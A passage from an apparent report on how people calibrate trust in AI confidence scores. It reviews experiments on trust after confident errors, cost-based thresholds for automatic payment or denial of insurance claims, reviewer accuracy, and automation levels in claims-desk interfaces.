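Li and Steyvers found that people learned faster from wrong answers when the AI was overconfident and from right answers when it was underconfident. With the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rate for trust in the system was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. People seem to have learned most from the outcomes that showed how their AI was miscalibrated. The rates come from a model that fits six values to each person's 50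 yes-or-no judgements, so their exact values are less certain than the reversal between the two AIs.

A larger experiment measured belief more directly, though without any stated confidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 outcomes, participants reported how likely the AI was to be right in future. The researchers compared the reports with those of an ideal learner who starts with a belief p₀ worth *S* past cases:

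belief = (S × p₀ + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Here too, an error shifts belief more than a success does. If someone starts with a belief of 70%, held as firmly as if it were based on ten cases, one failure lowers it to 64% and one success raises it to 73%. On average, participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the ideal learner.

That average combines two very different responses. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reports did not change after an outcome. When people did change their reports, they moved them nearly as far as the ideal learner did. Bigger surprises were more likely to produce a change. Failures were also slightly more likely to do so than equally surprising successes, which hints at a small bias in addition to the effect of surprise.

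The participants who never changed their report in 30 trials ended up off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, against 21.1 for everyone else, although both groups had started about equally far off. Some of them may still have learned something, because people round their answers and ignore small shifts. So an insurer that surveys its adjusters and finds steady trust in a system can't tell whether they have learned how good it is or have stopped updating.

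Surprise also depends on how hard the case looks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier findings that people think an AI is less accurate when it fails on an easy task than on a hard one. Li and Steyvers' model doesn't account for this, because in it expectations come only from the stated confidence. An adjuster may lose more trust when the system misreads the date on an invoice than when it makes a mistake about a disputed roof, even if its stated confidence was the same in both cases.

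People often trust an AI from the start, so its successes may not raise their trust much. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, models with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for models that had always been wrong. Participants tended to rely heavily on the models from the first conversations and less after evidence of errors, with little sign that reliance on the helpful models had to build up over time.

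### A run of confident errors

A reliable system can also go wrong for a while and then recover. Dhuliawala and colleagues studied this with a betting game in which 297 people each saw about 60 questions. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on their decision. They then learned the result and won or lost their stake.

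The control group saw only ordinary questions, on which the AI was right 70% of the time and stated higher confidence when it was right. A second group saw ten ordinary questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary questions. The control group bet 7 cents on average and the second group bet 5 cents. In a separate analysis comparing each person's bets before and after the errors, the drop was 1.4 cents.

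Other groups saw between one and nine confident errors.

| Confident errors | People | Average bet, up to question 40 | Correct judgements | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 27 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 39 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 30 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
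| 7 | 30 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 30 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

The drop after a single error could easily be due to chance. Bets fell further with three and five errors, then levelled off. Winnings kept falling because people who saw seven or nine errors also became worse at judging the AI. The groups are small, so differences between neighbouring rows are weak evidence.

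Participants were more forgiving of underconfidence. A group that saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40% lowered its bets less than the group that saw five confident errors. But after those questions it won 4.2 cents per question, nearly as little as the 4.0 cents won by the group with confident errors, while the control group won 5.2. Complaints from adjusters might therefore alert an insurer to an overconfident system sooner than to an underconfident one, even if the two cost about the same.

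Mistrust also spread to subjects in which the AI had made no confident errors. Two further groups saw both trivia and mathematics questions, and the AI made confident errors in only one of the subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. Biswas and colleagues saw a similar carry-over between their three tasks. People who ended one task with a belief ten points higher began the next about three to four points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable, since the same system produces all the answers. But an adjuster who has seen the system get theft claims wrong may then reject its sound recommendations on water damage.

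The confident errors in this game were more shocking than they would be from a well-calibrated system. On the ordinary questions, confidence ranged from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones, so every answer above 55% was right. Under the usual definition of calibration, three in ten answers marked 70% would have been wrong. The first confident error therefore broke a pattern that had always held. A supervisor who expects one in 20 answers at 95% to be wrong, and has already seen a few such errors, might be less shaken.

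The researchers calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) of the questions each group saw and, surprisingly, found almost no difference between the groups. They attribute this to the small number of miscalibrated questions. On the ordinary questions, the system's stated confidence had also been too low in the range above 55%, so adding some confident errors brought accuracy in that range closer to the stated confidence. An insurer that monitored only ECE could miss the errors that make its adjusters lose trust in the system.

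### Why judgement can recover before reliance

Li and Steyvers found that people adapt to bad confidence within 50 trials, which seems to conflict with Dhuliawala and colleagues' finding that only five confident errors do lasting damage to trust. This is partly because Li and Steyvers' AI was wrong in a consistent way, so participants could learn a rule to correct for it. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, the confident errors came without warning and then stopped, and participants couldn't know that the errors were over.

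The studies also measured different things. Li and Steyvers recorded only whether people judged the AI correctly, and on that measure the betting groups recovered too. After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as the control group, but they still bet less (5.3 cents, compared with the control group's 6.8).

A rough calculation shows how much each difference mattered. If people win their stake when they are right and lose it when they are wrong, then

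average winnings = average bet × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This gives 5.7 cents per question for the control group in the last part of the game and 4.2 for the group with five errors. If the five-error group had kept its own accuracy but bet like the control group, it would have won 5.4 cents. Caution therefore accounts for about 1.2 of the 1.5 cents it lost, and poorer judgement for the rest. For the group with nine errors, caution accounts for only about 0.7 of 1.8 cents, because its judgement had not fully recovered. The calculation does not account for people betting more when they are surer. The study's text also gives lower accuracy figures (78% after five confident errors and 89% for the control group) than its results by number of errors, so judgement may have recovered less than the table suggests.

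An adjuster in the same position might again judge most recommendations correctly but still reopen every file before signing. Trust would then seem to have recovered if measured by the adjuster's answers to "is the system right?", but not if measured by the time spent on each claim.

Other studies also find that people's trust in an AI can differ from their reliance on it. Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 228 people use a simulated AI for stock-market investments. Questionnaires detected changes in trust, while games with money at stake tracked reliance. If so, the bets in Dhuliawala and colleagues' game reflect what people were willing to do more than what they believed. In Lee, Cho and Woo (2026), *The Influences of AI Locus of Causality and Trust in AI*, people's own performance affected their trust in an AI,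 but that trust did not predict whether they later took its advice.

Isolated errors do less lasting harm to trust. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, asked 208 people to assess 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Reported trust fell after an error, whether it came early or late in the sequence, but soon recovered. Reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people more tolerant of a later mistake. This fits the betting game, where a single confident error had no clear effect but a run of five did.

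*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, the one direct test of whether displaying confidence helps to repair trust after an error, found no advantage. In the study, 68 people saw a language model answer 20 trivia questions and get the third one wrong. Some then saw confidence scores, some saw an explanation of what the system could do, and some could give feedback. Trust dropped immediately in all the groups and then recovered in the same pattern, quickly at first and more slowly later. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference.

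### Studies over weeks and years

Most of the experiments described so far were short, but Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, followed people for longer, in six studies of corporate credit rating with three sessions each. An AI gave advice that was more accurate than the participants' own ratings. Over time, participants' first estimates, made before they saw the advice, moved closer to the AI's recommendations.

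The same team had described the method in a 2022 conference paper, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* It reports two experiments in which 257 business students rated 30 companies over about two months, using 18 facts about each company and a 20-grade scale. After making an estimate, they saw the AI's and could change their own, which they did in 2,520 of 7,710 decisions (33%). When their estimate was further from the AI's, they were more likely to change it but moved it a smaller share of the distance.

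The participants learned only their overall performance at the end of each session, so they could not tell which ratings had been wrong. Repeated exposure to the advice may have taught them to imitate the AI but not when to doubt it. Imitation helped here because the AI was the better judge. In claims work, however, an adjuster whose first impressions have drifted towards the system's is a weaker independent check on it, and an accuracy score may not show this.

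When participants also saw the company's credit rating from the previous year, their first estimates were less similar to the AI's. *The Confidence Equation*, the team's own summary in the Journal of Management Studies, reports that participants were much more likely to follow the AI if the old rating was close to its recommendation, and fell back on intuition when the two conflicted. Studies with full-time employees gave broadly similar results. An engineer's report could have a similar effect in a roof claim, although it would usually be better evidence than last year's credit rating.

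*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation from Eindhoven, covers the longest period. It includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Early experiences could anchor people's behaviour, so when the AI's performance changed, they relied on it too much or too little for a time. As people became familiar with the AI, they grew more tolerant of its errors, which may not always be appropriate, according to the dissertation.

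The logistics professionals came to trust their tool even though they knew it was imperfect. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) takes this to mean that long-term trust depends on factors besides performance, including transparency, consistency and the professionals' own values. Their trust may have been well calibrated, since an expert can know where a tool fails and trust it elsewhere. Interviews alone cannot show whether the professionals trusted the tool in this way or out of habit.

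None of these longer studies is reported to have varied an AI's stated confidence. They support the view that trust in a system changes over weeks and that first impressions matter, but they don't show whether a professional's trust in the signal improves as it did for Li and Steyvers' participants.

### From a short game to a claims desk

Li and Steyvers' experiment took about nine minutes and the betting game about seven. The general pattern probably applies to professional work. Surprising outcomes should change an adjuster's mind more than expected ones, and a confident error should reduce trust more than a hesitant one. Adjusters probably won't learn at the same speed, mainly because the signals in the games were so strong.

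Judging by how Li and Steyvers generated the confidence scores, AUROC was above 0.99 in every version of their AI except the reversed one. It was about 0.96 on the ordinary questions in the betting game. The claims desk's system has an AUROC of only 0.64, and most of the published values that Yona and colleagues reviewed were between 0.70 and 0.85. A player can learn in a few dozen trials that almost every answer above 50% is right, but an adjuster has to detect a much weaker tendency.

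When the signal is weak, luck strongly affects what people learn. The desk's recommendations marked 95% are right 90% of the time. If each adjuster sees the outcomes of ten of them, 35% will see no errors and 26% will see two or more. The first group has reason to think the system is as accurate as its stated confidence, and the second to think it is badly overconfident, although they all use the same system. Pooling outcomes across the desk and showing everyone the results would remove much of this difference.

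Adjusters also have more evidence than the players, whose questions were deliberately made impossible to judge, so confidence was their only clue. An adjuster can compare a recommendation with the policy and the photographs, and may spot an error before any official outcome arrives. That could speed up learning, at least on claims the adjuster judges well. But the players got an instant and certain answer every time, while adjusters seldom get one, and they have time to forget when similar claims come days apart. Li and Steyvers list delayed feedback and longer-term memory among the questions their experiment leaves open.

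In the betting game, accepting a wrong answer also cost the same as rejecting a right one. For a risk-neutral player, any bet with a better than even chance of winning was worth making at the full ten cents, so players who became cautious after the errors gave up money they could expect to win. But an adjuster who stays cautious about denials after a run of confident mistakes may be acting sensibly, because a wrong denial could leave a policyholder unable to repair a roof.

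An insurer could settle some of these questions by testing the system on its own staff, but not with the usual kind of trial. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Many trials show the advice on a random selection of cases and hide it on the rest. Because the same person handles both, experience with the advice can also affect their decisions on the cases without it, so comparing the two sets of cases no longer isolates the effect of the advice.

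They propose splitting the total effect of assistance in two:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the difference the advice makes to a first-time user. The habituation effect is the further difference that comes from continued use. To separate them, the insurer would assign some adjusters to use the system throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop on staggered dates. Suppose that first-time users make six more correct decisions in every hundred than colleagues without the system, which is roughly what a one-week trial would measure, while adjusters who have used it for three months make only two more. The habituation effect is then minus four, perhaps because people have stopped checking the advice, or because a few confident errors have made them trust the system less.

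## How unequal error costs decide which cases need a person

An insurer that can't have a person check every claim has to decide which ones the system may settle alone. A single confidence threshold would treat wrongful denials and wrongful payments alike, although they harm different people. If the insurer can estimate the cost of each kind of mistake and of a review, it can calculate how confident the system must be to pay a claim and to deny one without a person.

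### Two thresholds instead of one

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is valid. A wrongful denial costs *D*, a wrongful payment costs *P*, and a review costs *r* and, for now, always finds the right answer. An automatic payment is a mistake only if the claim is invalid, and an automatic denial only if it is valid, so the expected costs are

automatic payment: (1 − p) × P

automatic denial: p × D

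review: r

The insurer should pay automatically if (1 − p)P is below r, deny automatically if pD is below r, and otherwise send the claim to a person.

Suppose that D is 10, P is 1 and r is 0.3. The system may then pay a claim once it is 70% confident that the claim is valid, because a 30% chance of a mistake costing 1 has an expected cost of 0.3, the same as a review. To deny a claim, it needs 97% confidence that the claim is invalid, because a 3% chance of a mistake costing 10 also has an expected cost of 0.3. A person should review every claim that meets neither threshold, including the roof denial marked 95%, which has an expected cost of 0.5. The claims desk's system never states more than 95% confidence, so at these costs an adjuster would review every denial it recommends, while its payments marked 80% or 95% would go through without review.

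The idea of letting a machine decline to decide goes back to C. K. Chow, who published a rule for it in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a mistake costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the machine should decide only when its confidence is above 1 − *c*, whichever class it predicts. The insurer's two thresholds would likewise be the same, at 70%, if D and P were both 1.

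Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the rule for unequal costs when there is no reviewer. If right decisions cost nothing, the system should deny a claim only when

p < P / (P + D)

which is 1 in 11, or about 9%, in this example. A claim with a 10% chance of being valid is probably invalid, but paying it costs 0.9 in expectation and denying it costs 1.0. Elkan's own example is a bank that sensibly refuses a large card transaction although it is most likely legitimate. At p = 1/11, paying and denying both cost 0.91, so reviews are worth having for some claims as long as each costs less than that.

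### When the stated confidence is wrong

These thresholds assume that the stated confidence is accurate. If denials with a stated confidence of 97% are right only 90% of the time, each has an expected cost of 1.0, compared with 0.3 for a review. Paying all of those claims without review would cost less, at 0.9 each. The same seven points of overconfidence add much less to the cost of payments. If payments with a stated confidence of 70% are right 63% of the time, the expected cost of each rises from 0.30 to 0.37.

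*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. An insurer can set these thresholds from outcomes on past claims instead of assuming the stated confidence is accurate.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applies unequal error costs to support tickets that a system sends to one of eight teams. A correct routing costs 0, a human decision 1 and a wrong routing 5, so the system should route a ticket only if its choice has at least an 80% chance of being right. But for a simple classifier based on word frequencies, a threshold of 60% stated confidence gave the lowest cost on a separate set of tickets. On new tickets, this threshold cut the average cost by 38.1% compared with routing everything,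 and reduced wrong routings from 15.3% of tickets to 3.5%.

The threshold was so low because the classifier was underconfident. Gupta's results imply that it routed about 85% of tickets correctly when its stated confidence was between 60% and 70%, and about 73% when it was between 50% and 60%. The true chance of a correct routing therefore crossed 80% at a stated confidence of around 60%. A developer who applied the formula directly to the stated confidence would have sent many correct routings to a person.

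Gupta also tried four small language models, each with and without examples in the prompt. After recalibration, seven of the eight set-ups sent every ticket to a person at the 80% threshold, and the eighth routed only 19 of 1,000. The best of them was right on 47.7% of tickets, and one gave every ticket 100% confidence. These models were at a disadvantage because they saw at most 24 examples, while the trained classifiers learned from 33,486 tickets.

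Developers may still need to do the calculation themselves even if they tell the model how serious each mistake is. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models hardly changed how often they declined as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

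*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted when four models declined to answer. But a model can decline more often when it is less confident and still use the same confidence cut-off when mistakes become more serious.

The remedy is to apply the threshold in ordinary software, outside the model. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this on a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more for wrong answers, all ten models scored better. But they still averaged below zero, the score for never answering, because they were so overconfident.

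A strict threshold is also harder to test. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the number of independent test cases, all of them right, that would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than *e*:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − e)

For payments, where the insurer can tolerate an error rate of up to 30%, nine cases with no errors are enough. For denials, where the limit is 3%, the insurer needs 99 cases with no errors, or 157 if one is wrong. A limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 cases with no errors.

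*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined predictions of whether the Columbia River would be warm enough to harm salmon. It set the cost of missing a warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1, so the system needed 99% confidence to call a day safe but only 67% to call it warm. The paper compared the system's own confidence with a separate model trained to estimate the system's errors. The separate model had a higher AUROC (0.889 against 0.869), but it sent more days to a person (44% against 31%) and led to higher costs per day (0.567 against 0.416). It had to recognize risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 examples.

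### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now suppose that the reviewer catches only half of the system's wrong decisions, though never overturns a right one. A review still costs 0.3 but removes only half of the expected cost of a mistake. It is worthwhile for a proposed payment if

0.5 × (1 − p) × 1 > 0.3, so p is below 0.40

and for a proposed denial if

0.5 × p × 10 > 0.3, so p is above 0.06

The range worth reviewing shrinks from 0.03–0.70 to 0.06–0.40. In general, a reviewer who catches a share *h* of the errors has the same effect on the thresholds as a perfect reviewer who costs r/h. In this example, if the reviewer catches fewer than a third of the errors, no claim is worth reviewing.

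The formula allows more automatic denials when reviewers are poor. The system now needs only 94% confidence to deny a claim automatically. At 95%, an automatic denial costs 0.50 and a reviewed one 0.55, so the formula favours automatic denial. But a perfect review would cost only 0.30, so it may be better to improve the reviewing. The insurer largely controls the quality of reviews because it decides how much time and evidence its adjusters get. It could therefore allow them four minutes per claim, then cite the resulting mistakes as a reason to do without them.

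The decision the system proposes also matters. The range from 0.06 to 0.40 assumes that the system proposes the decision with the lower expected cost, which is payment when p is above 1/11. For a claim with a 30% chance of being valid, an automatic payment costs 0.70, and a proposed payment that an adjuster checks costs 0.65. But most systems would propose denial, the likelier answer. If the adjuster misses half of the wrongful denials, the expected cost is 0.30 + 1.50, or 1.80. For such claims, an adjuster who tends to go along with the system could do more harm than automatic payment.

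A reviewer who decides each claim afresh can make mistakes in both directions. Yu and colleagues write the cost of such a review, for a reviewer with accuracy *a*, as

r + (1 − a) × (pD + (1 − p)P)

In *InsClaimBench* (2026), four claims experts decided a sample of constructed insurance cases without seeing the reference answers, and matched the reference decision on whether to pay 96.79% of the time. With reviewers that accurate, cases are worth reviewing when confidence is between about 3% and 52%. The insurer should then pay automatically from 52% confidence instead of 70%, because even a good reviewer occasionally makes the costly mistake of denying a valid claim.

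Human review can therefore make a system less accurate. Yu and colleagues show that it raises accuracy only if reviewers are more accurate than the system on the claims they review, which are usually harder than average. In the river study, reviewers had to be right more than 93% of the time to improve overall accuracy. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

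When reviewers were 70% accurate, taking their errors into account cut the daily cost from 1.994 to 1.563. But the daily cost was only 0.596 for a fully automatic system with a threshold based on the error costs. An insurer should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy before relying on them.

### When there are too few reviewers

If adjusters can't review every claim in the range, they should start with the ones where a review saves the most. Yu and colleagues prove that this order makes the best use of a fixed number of reviews and that each review saves less than the one before.

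With a perfect reviewer and the same costs as before, the claims most worth checking are those the system is about 91% confident should be denied. Reviewing one of these, which has a 9% chance of being valid, saves about 0.6. Reviewing a claim with an even chance of being valid saves 0.2, since the alternative is to pay it at an expected cost of 0.5. An adjuster who worked through the queue from the lowest confidence upward would therefore reach the claims most worth checking late.

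When false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, the goal is to make the most correct decisions, and *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that people should then start with the least certain cases, those closest to 50%. Muric and Minton searched for the best pair of thresholds for a given number of reviews, measuring success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both kinds of error. In a simulation in which people reviewed 20% of cases, the best F1 was about 0.93. For a real system that matches records, it was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% reviewed. But they had no ground truth for those records, so they calculated the score by assuming that the system was calibrated and the reviewers perfect. The result for that system shows how little review a very confident system would need if its confidence were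 justified.

A shortage of reviewers raises the effective cost of each review. If adjusters have time only for claims where a review saves more than 0.3 after its own cost of 0.3, the effective cost is 0.6, and the range for review is again 0.06 to 0.40, as with the reviewer who misses half of the errors. The effective cost also changes with the workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost for each minute of checking, because time spent on one case delays the others, and in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) the cost of sending a case to an expert also depends on the queue. After a hailstorm, a system that strictly followed this calculation would therefore deny more roof claims automatically, just when many of them are probably valid. The insurer could avoid this by hiring temporary adjusters or by paying more small claims without review.

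Telling reviewers what to look for also helps. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated checks on US food benefits. A general check of one part of a case took ten minutes and had a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. When AI had flagged a specific discrepancy, the check took five minutes and corrected a real error 80% of the time. This lowers r/h from 20 minutes to about six. Ranking cases by risk alone could also bring states' error rates below a federal limit, but in the median state it cost about seven times as much as combining the rankings with AI flags. These savings depend on assumptions about the AI that Chohlas-Wood has not yet tested on real case files.

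### Whose costs count

The figure of 10 for a wrongful denial is made up, and changing it changes who decides the claim. In the table, P stays at 1, r stays at 0.3, and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Cost of a wrongful denial | Confidence needed to deny automatically | Error-free test denials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 9 |
| 10 | 97% | 99 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 998 |

The threshold for automatic payment stays at 70% in every row, so a disagreement about D is entirely about denials.

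Setting D from the insurer's own costs can make denial the cheaper choice at every value of *p*, even though the insurer is the obvious party to set D, since it runs the system and knows what reviews cost. Suppose a claim is for $10,000, and wrongly denying it costs the insurer $2,000 on average in appeals and lost customers. Paying the claim costs the insurer $10,000 whether or not it is valid, while denying it costs $2,000 at most, so denial is always cheaper. Elkan calls a set of costs reasonable only if a wrong decision costs more than the right one would have, and shows that when one kind of error doesn't meet this condition, the cheapest policy can be to give every case the same answer.

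The solution is to measure both costs against what the policy entitles each side to. Elkan warns that people often measure the costs of different errors from different baselines, and found this mistake in a widely used dataset on bank loans. Measured against the correct decision, a wrongful payment costs the insurer $10,000, some of which other policyholders may eventually pay through their premiums. A wrongful denial costs the claimant $10,000 plus any losses that follow, such as rain damage or months of rent. D is therefore larger than P, even without considering that a household can bear the loss less easily than an insurer. A quick, successful appeal would reduce D, but only for claimants who appeal.

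Claimants know these consequences best, but they don't bear the cost of wrongful payments, so they have little reason to accept any automatic denial. D also differs between claimants. A $10,000 denial may only annoy the owner of a holiday home but force another family out of its only home. Elkan allows costs to vary from case to case, so an insurer could require more confidence for denials that would do more damage.

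A regulator can weigh the costs of both kinds of error, but may penalize only the errors it measures. Under a 2025 law, American states will have to pay part of the cost of food benefits from October 2027 if their payment error rate is 6% or more. Officials estimate this rate, which includes overpayments and underpayments, from a sample of households that receive benefits, so it leaves out households that a state wrongly turned away. A state that considered only the penalty would have a strong reason to prevent overpayments but much less reason to prevent wrongful denials. Chohlas-Wood, whose simulations don't show whether AI-assisted checks would reduce wrongful denials, recommends that trials also measure access to the correct benefits.

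Courts and liability insurers can also put a price on errors. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) studies insurance for companies whose AI systems cause harm. It cites malpractice payments of close to $1 million per litigated case for failing to diagnose breast cancer, compared with about $1,200 in follow-up care for a false alarm. It proposes that insurers require, as a condition of cover, a threshold chosen to limit the worst losses instead of the average loss. In its mammography example, a threshold chosen for accuracy carried 77% more of this extreme risk in routine screening, and 297% more when doctors were investigating a suspected problem. But liability covers only harm that someone pays for, so a patient who never sues adds nothing to D.

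### Limits instead of prices

When an insurer denies a medical treatment, the harm may be pain, disability or death, and many people would object to adding these to the cost of an adjuster's time. Elkan points out that costs need not be monetary and can include the severity of an illness. But the formula compares pD with r, so both must still be measured on a common scale.

One argument for putting a price on errors is that every confidence threshold already implies one. An insurer that lets a system deny treatment without review at 97% confidence, to save $30, is acting as if a wrongful denial costs no more than $1,000, since 3% of $1,000 is $30. Stating the figure at least lets others challenge it. The objection is that once harm has a price, enough small savings can outweigh any injury.

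Lonkar would use monetary estimates only where evidence supports them, and otherwise report how often errors of each severity occur. The people responsible for the process set a maximum rate for each critical kind of error before anyone sees the test results, and good performance elsewhere can't compensate for exceeding it. They choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it once on another. If no threshold meets the limits, the system doesn't qualify to act alone, and they may not relax the limits afterwards. Lonkar has business, control and risk managers define the losses, but not the claimant. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) also avoids monetary estimates. It sets the two thresholds from limits on how many cases of each class the system may leave undecided.

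Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, applied preset error limits to a system that could approve a financial transaction, block it or send it to an analyst. At most 2% of automatic approvals could be fraudulent (0.1% in one dataset), and at most 5% of automatic blocks could be legitimate transactions. Assuming that error rates had not changed since the latest checks, the system could handle 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of transactions in the three datasets without an analyst. Almost all of these were approvals, and only one dataset provided enough evidence to allow any automatic blocking.

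Collecting that evidence also takes reviewers' time. In Deng's data on online purchases, analysts had to review 27.0% of transactions when 5% were picked at random for checking, because the system had too little evidence to approve more on its own. Their total workload fell to 23.2% when 10% were picked, but rose to 37.6% when 30% were picked.

A system can also meet a limit on its average error rate while denying individual claims that a person should review. Suppose a system denies 100 claims, of which 90 each have a 1% chance of being valid and ten each have a 20% chance. The average is 2.9%, within a 3% limit. But with D at 10, each of those ten denials has an expected cost of 2.0, nearly seven times the cost of a review. The insurer should therefore apply the limit at each level of confidence and for each type of claim, wherever it has enough cases.

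The strictest limit, which some laws impose, is to ban automatic denials. This amounts to making D, the cost of a wrongful denial, infinite, so no one has to decide how large D should be. But reviewers can still make mistakes. If adjusters catch half of the wrongful denials that the system proposes, a person will have approved the other half before they reach claimants.

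## Interfaces that change human authority with confidence

A threshold determines which claims reach an adjuster. The interface determines how much control the adjuster has, because it sets what the adjuster sees and what happens if the adjuster does nothing. One insurer might show an adjuster the denial of a roof claim and wait for a signature before sending the letter. Another might show the same denial and mail the letter at five o'clock unless the adjuster stops it.

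### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe such differences with a ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) set it out in their textbook *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*. At level 1, the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a set time to veto the action before going ahead. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if its own rules call for it, and at level 10 it leaves the person out entirely.

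An interface that responds to confidence can change its position on this scale from one claim to the next. The table shows six designs applied to the claims desk, with 95% counted as high confidence, 80% as medium and 60% as low.

| Design | Levels | High confidence | Middle confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster decides first | 1, then 4 | Records a decision, then sees the AI's and may switch | The same | The same |
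| AI advises with a score | 4 or 5 | Sees "deny, 95%" and can accept, check or overrule | Sees "deny, 80%", with the same choices | Sees "deny, 60%", with the same choices |
| AI advises in bands | 4 or 5 | Sees "deny, above 70%" | Sees the same message | Sees "deny, below 70%" |
| AI withholds doubtful answers | 4 or 5, down to 1 | Sees the recommendation | Sees the relevant evidence but no recommendation | Sees only the file and decides alone |
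| AI acts unless vetoed | 6, down to 1 | Can stop the action before a deadline | Must approve the action first | Decides alone |
| AI acts and is audited | 7 or 8, down to 5 | Sees a sample of finished claims and can reopen them | Makes a quick check before the action | Reviews the whole claim before the action |

In the first three designs, the adjuster makes every decision and confidence changes only the information on the screen. In the other three, confidence also changes what the adjuster has to do. The last design also partly resembles level 9, since the system's own score determines whether an adjuster hears about a claim in time to change it.

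The scale also applies separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An insurer could automate the reading of invoices and policies almost completely and still keep the decision to deny a claim at level 4.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

When an adjuster records a decision before seeing the AI's, the insurer gets an opinion that the system has not influenced. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that committing to an answer first also made people less likely to accept wrong advice, as designers had hoped. In another experiment, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed less often with an AI that displayed its confidence.

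Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They asked 298 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. Roughly half the participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. The rest answered first, then saw the suggestion and could switch. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 1.6 times as high in the group that answered first. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to the advice.

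The result comes from only four wrong suggestions, and participants earned the same £3 however well they did. They also saw no confidence score, so the experiment does not show whether a low score would have protected them. The radiologists had both expertise and a score, and either could explain why they behaved differently. On present evidence, an insurer can't count on this design to reduce over-reliance.

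Participants who answered first also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes against 13.8 for the others. As a compromise, Spillner and colleagues raise the possibility of asking for a first decision only when the AI's confidence is low. But adjusters would soon learn that a request means the system is unsure. An insurer could prevent this by making the same request on a random selection of high-confidence claims.

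### Why a single cut-off can beat a score

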